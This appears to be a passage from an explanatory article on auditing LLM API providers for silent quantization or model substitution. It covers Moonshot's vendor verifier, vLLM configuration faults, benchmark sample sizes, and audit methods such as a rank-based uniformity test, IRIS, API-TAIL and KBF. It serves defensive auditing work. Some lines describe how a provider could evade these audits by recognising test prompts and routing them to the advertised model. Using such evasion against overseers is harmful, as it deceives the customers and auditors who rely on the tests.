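| MMMU Pro | asks questions about many kinds of images | errors in preparing images for the model |
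| AIME 2025 | sets mathematics problems that need very long answers | KV cache bugs and losses from quantization |
| ToolCall | compares when and how the model calls tools | wrong decisions about tools, badly formed calls |
| SWE-Bench | runs a full programming agent | faults that appear only over many steps |

The AIME check is the most relevant to precision. Moonshot's own service scored 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. Moonshot has not released the programming test, because it depends on a separate sandbox.

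Results for other companies come from the older tool-call test, which Moonshot ran on 15 November 2025 with 4,000 requests. It measures two things. The first is whether a host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If A is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and B is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made, then

trigger score = 2 × A × B / (A + B)

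The second is the share of calls in a valid format. These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2:

| Service | Tool calls | Trigger score | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM (open serving software) | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang (open serving software) | 1,269 | at least 80% | 73.1% |
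| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

When Moonshot retested its own service, the trigger score, which measures agreement on when to call tools, averaged only 84% because the model's answers are partly random. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80%. Groq and Nebius did not meet that threshold, and Nebius made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's service. On Kimi K2 Thinking, a host called Chutes made 3,657 calls, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's service.

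Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi, so it gains when competing hosts look unreliable. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* points readers to an outside evaluation that favoured the official service. But the company publishes the test program and half of the requests, so a host can check its own result. Keeping the other half private makes it harder for a host to prepare for the test.

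### Lower precision or a configuration error

A bad result on this test is weak evidence that a host has lowered the model's precision. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the same version of Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, where Moonshot's service made almost 1,300. The engineer traced the failures to three faults, none of which involved precision:

1. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continued the text of the conversation instead of replying to it.
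2. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a small data structure. The template that builds the prompt then pasted the code for that structure into the conversation.
3. Kimi labels each tool call in a fixed format. If the conversation contained labels in another format, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM threw the whole call away because it couldn't read the label.

After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The trigger score reached 83.6%, about what Moonshot's service scores against itself, so the model was now calling tools at about the right times. Almost a quarter of its calls were still invalid, in some cases because the model called a tool that wasn't included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool, which vLLM lacked. Several hosts, including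 Together, had almost the same results as plain vLLM and SGLang, with normal trigger scores and 72 to 73% valid calls. They most likely ran similar software without that safeguard.

Moonshot likewise found that wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Such errors are easy to find, so it makes sense to look for them first. A customer can check the settings and then, if the host allows it, build the complete prompt by hand and send that instead of a list of messages. The engineer found the first fault this way. If the answers improve, the template is wrong. Configuration errors tend to do serious damage to one kind of request, while rounding usually does small damage that grows with the length and difficulty of the answer. This pattern is only a clue, because a bug in code written for quantized weights can look like severe rounding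 damage. The host can determine the cause by running the 16-bit weights in the same software with the same settings.

### How many prompts a benchmark comparison needs

A customer who suspects a general loss of quality can repeat a benchmark and compare the scores. Suppose the service used to answer 80% of questions correctly and the customer wants to detect a fall to 77%. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detect a real fall 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. For two independent samples of questions, one before and one after the suspected change:

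prompts per sample = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the power. Using 80% for both samples, a common shortcut, gives about 2,800. A customer who kept the old answers can ask the same questions again and use the paired test described earlier. If 10% of the results change, the paired test needs about 870 questions. Random sampling raises the share that changes, so the real number may be higher.

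These figures assume that the whole service got worse. Suppose, for illustration, that answers from Anthropic's misconfigured servers scored 10 points below normal. If all requests had gone to those servers, about 290 prompts per sample would have been enough to detect the drop. In the worst hour, 16% of requests were affected, which would lower the overall score by 1.6 points. Detecting that would take about 10,000 prompts per sample, all sent within that hour. With 0.8% of requests affected, as in early August, it would take nearly 4 million.

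Testing more often also raises the risk of false alarms. Someone who tests an unchanged service every day for a month at the 5% significance level has a 79% chance of at least one. For daily tests, a threshold of about 0.2% keeps the monthly chance of a false alarm near 5%.

Benchmarks are usually not sensitive enough to detect a switch to FP8. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their FP8 versions. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU before quantization and 77.8% after it, and its FP8 version scored higher on GPQA Diamond, at 33.2% against 29.6%. The clearest drop was in the smaller Llama-3-8B, which fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test. A provider can also evade detection by recognising well-known benchmark questions and sending only those to the full model.

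Simpler methods did no better. Classifiers trained to distinguish the original model's text from that of its FP8 or INT8 version were right 49 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar classifiers tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking the model about its own size or precision gave a reliable answer less than 5% of the time.

Token probabilities contain much more information, but customers can use them for this only if the service returns them and they have a copy of the model to compare with. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock did not return them. Cai and colleagues also found that the same model gives slightly different probabilities on different chips and software, so a small difference is weak evidence of a downgrade.

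### The rank-based uniformity test

A customer with a trusted copy of an open model can learn more from the text alone by checking how typical each answer is. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this in four steps:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and collect 100 answers to each prompt from the trusted copy.
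2. Score every answer. For each token, the trusted copy ranks the whole vocabulary by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens used. An answer whose three tokens rank 1st, 1st and 8th scores (0 + 0 + 2.08) / 3 = 0.69.
3. For each prompt, find the share of the trusted copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

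If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the trusted answers, so the shares should be even. A different model produces too many answers near one end or in the middle. With the n shares sorted from smallest to largest, the test adds up their distances from a perfectly even spread:

W = 1 / (12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1) / (2n) − i-th share )²

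A value of W counts as a detection if chance alone would produce a higher one less than 5% of the time. The prompts look like normal traffic, so the provider cannot easily recognise the test.

Zhu and colleagues let the share of answers from a quantized version vary from 0 to 100% and averaged the chance of detection over that range. A very sensitive test would score close to 1, and one that raises nothing but false alarms would score about 0.05. They compared the rank test with an older method, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples of text character by character:

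| Model | Rank test, 4 bits | Older test, 4 bits | Rank test, 8 bits | Older test, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test is moderately good at detecting 4-bit versions of small models and nearly useless for 8-bit ones. Missing an 8-bit version matters less, because these versions lose little accuracy and seem to keep most of their refusals.

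On live services, the rank test found a difference in at least 96% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B from both Nebius and Novita. That doesn't establish that either company had quantized the model. The older test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B every time, but only because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When the space was restored, the test's detection rate fell to 21%.

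### IRIS

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that requires access to a trusted service running the model, but not a copy of the model's weights. It works by prompting for random strings, such as 16 random bits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain opening digits.

The auditor first collects strings from the trusted service and from models that a dishonest provider might substitute. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that a string came from the trusted service. Any string with an unusually low probability counts as a tell. If substitutes produce tells at rate q and handle a share e of the requests, then the number of requests needed to see at least one tell with 95% probability is about

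requests = ln(20) / (e × q)

The auditor works out this number before contacting the suspect service. Afterwards, the share of tells gives an estimate of how much traffic the substitute handled:

estimated share = (observed tell rate − honest tell rate) / (q − honest tell rate)

In tests on 17 commercial and open models, IRIS used 80 requests per audit. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, IRIS detected it in 85% of audits. The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly close relatives or models whose strings were not distinctive enough.

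For quantization, Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of small Qwen3 models. When they asked for 16 random bits and ignored differences in length and format, about 35% of the 4-bit model's strings were tells at 0.6 billion parameters, 74% at 1.7 billion and 100% at 4 billion. Asking the smallest model for a number between 1 and 100 revealed nothing once they excluded length, so detection depends heavily on the question.

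The formula underestimates the number of requests needed when only some go to the 4-bit version. For the smallest model, with q at 0.37 in the first run and a tenth of requests affected, it gives about 80. But about 3% of strings from a second run of the 16-bit model were also tells, so 80 requests to a service running only that model would produce two or three. The auditor therefore needs roughly 400 requests to distinguish a rate of 6.4% from one of 3% while keeping the rates of false alarms and missed downgrades at 5% each. If every request goes to the 4-bit version, about ten are enough.

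Three small models are weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that precision cuts get easier to detect as models grow, and their own data on a much larger model suggest the opposite. They compared two hosts of DeepSeek-V3.2, one advertising FP4 and the other FP8. With eight requests, IRIS separated them with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It separated two hosts of Qwen3-235B, at BF16 and FP8, perfectly, but the FP8 host returned only one or two different strings in a hundred requests, which its sampling settings may explain better than its precision. In another live test, IRIS told 14 of 15 pairs of hosts apart, which again shows that the services differed but doesn't identify the cause.

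A provider could also recognise requests for random strings and answer them with the model it advertises. Zhang and colleagues got around one such filter by asking for the bits in a made-up line from a device log. A provider could still evade the test if it recognised every request for randomness, however worded.

### Allowing for honest differences

All these methods work best when the auditor knows the service's exact settings, but providers often don't document them. A provider may use a different temperature than the auditor expects, discourage repetition or add its own standing instruction. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, set the alarm thresholds of earlier tests high enough to allow for these legitimate differences. At those thresholds, the rank test and the older text comparison never detected a different model that answered 10% of 200 requests.

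API-TAIL measures how improbable each answer is under a trusted copy of the model. It first adjusts the temperature so that the answers as a whole look typical, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, and then counts the individual answers that still stand out as improbable. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. An audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took a few minutes on one chip. The false alarm rate on 26 honest services never exceeded 6.9%. The method failed completely in one test case, where an older Qwen model replaced a newer one of the same size.

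This method accepts FP8 as a legitimate configuration, so it isn't designed to detect a cut to FP8. Model swaps have become much easier to detect. *KBF* (2026), which tests facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, caught all 155 swaps it tried without flagging any of 16 genuine services. A precision cut remains hard to prove from text alone, especially at 8 bits or when it affects only part of the traffic.

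### What user complaints are worth

One person's impression is weak evidence of a downgrade. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are unsatisfactory and 100,000 people each ask it ten questions in a day. By chance, about 3,300 of them will find at least half of their answers unsatisfactory, and some will say online that the model has got worse. People also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, and someone who has read that it has declined may notice mistakes they used to overlook.

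The number of complaints is more informative. If the unsatisfactory share rises from 20% to 23%, a loss that takes thousands of benchmark questions to detect, the number of people with such a bad day rises by more than 70%, from about 3,300 to 5,700. News coverage can also raise complaints, so a jump justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a fault.

Users also noticed real faults before the companies' own tests detected them, in August 2025 and in spring 2026. The most useful reports describe a specific symptom, such as a Thai word in an English answer, which points to the code that chooses tokens. A complaint like "Claude feels dumber" gives an engineer nothing to look for. A customer who suspects a downgrade should keep the prompt, the full answer, the time and any request number, then run a fixed set of questions.

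### What providers could disclose

Much of this detection work would be unnecessary if providers disclosed, with each answer, the exact model version, the precision of the weights and KV cache, the reasoning effort, and whether the service was in a degraded mode. An operator that logs its degraded modes already has the last of these. Some hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter advertise their precision, and Cai and colleagues call on providers to include quantization in their version details.

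Public status pages are much vaguer. OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October. In the first update, the company listed three affected parts of the API and said it was investigating a potential issue. Customers couldn't tell from the update whether answers were slower, failing or worse.

The main argument for disclosure is that customers can't test a change they don't know about. A hospital that checked a model's refusals in March needs to know if the provider reduced its precision to 4 bits in April. Researchers need the same information to repeat an experiment, and auditors need it to choose the right reference copy.

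Providers have reasons to object to disclosure. Precision is a poor guide to quality, since two 4-bit versions of the same model can differ more from each other than a good one differs from the original. Customers might therefore avoid a well-made 4-bit version and pay more for no benefit. Competitors could also learn something about a company's costs from the details. And a notice that the service is degraded could help someone time harmful requests for when refusals are weaker.

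The last objection is the most serious, but blocking modes that fail their refusal tests is a better remedy than secrecy. The first objection is a good reason to publish test results alongside the format. A version number that changes whenever the weights, precision or default effort changes would meet most customers' needs and reveal little about costs. Customers could then repeat their tests when the number changes instead of every day.

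Customers would still have to trust what the provider discloses. Some recent chips can sign a statement of which software and weights they have loaded, and customers can check that statement against a published fingerprint of the model. In tests by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this protected mode lowered output by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%. The check works best for open models. With a closed model, customers could confirm only that the provider is running the same file as before.

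Some general laws already apply. Under the European Union's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company may change an ongoing consumer digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows the change for a valid reason and the company clearly informs consumers. If the change harms their use of the service more than slightly, the company must tell them in advance and they may cancel. A switch to FP8 that lowers scores by 0.2 points would probably count as minor, but a switch to a much weaker model probably wouldn't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises one model and serves another takes a legal risk. The risk is less clear for a company that lowers precision without ever having stated which precision it used.

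Business customers can ask for contracts that specify a model version, a minimum precision and notice of any change. A limit on measured losses in quality or safety is easier to enforce than a promise about precision, because the customer can check it without access to the provider's systems. The contract could name a fixed set of questions and harmful requests, the settings for running them and the largest loss the customer will accept on each.
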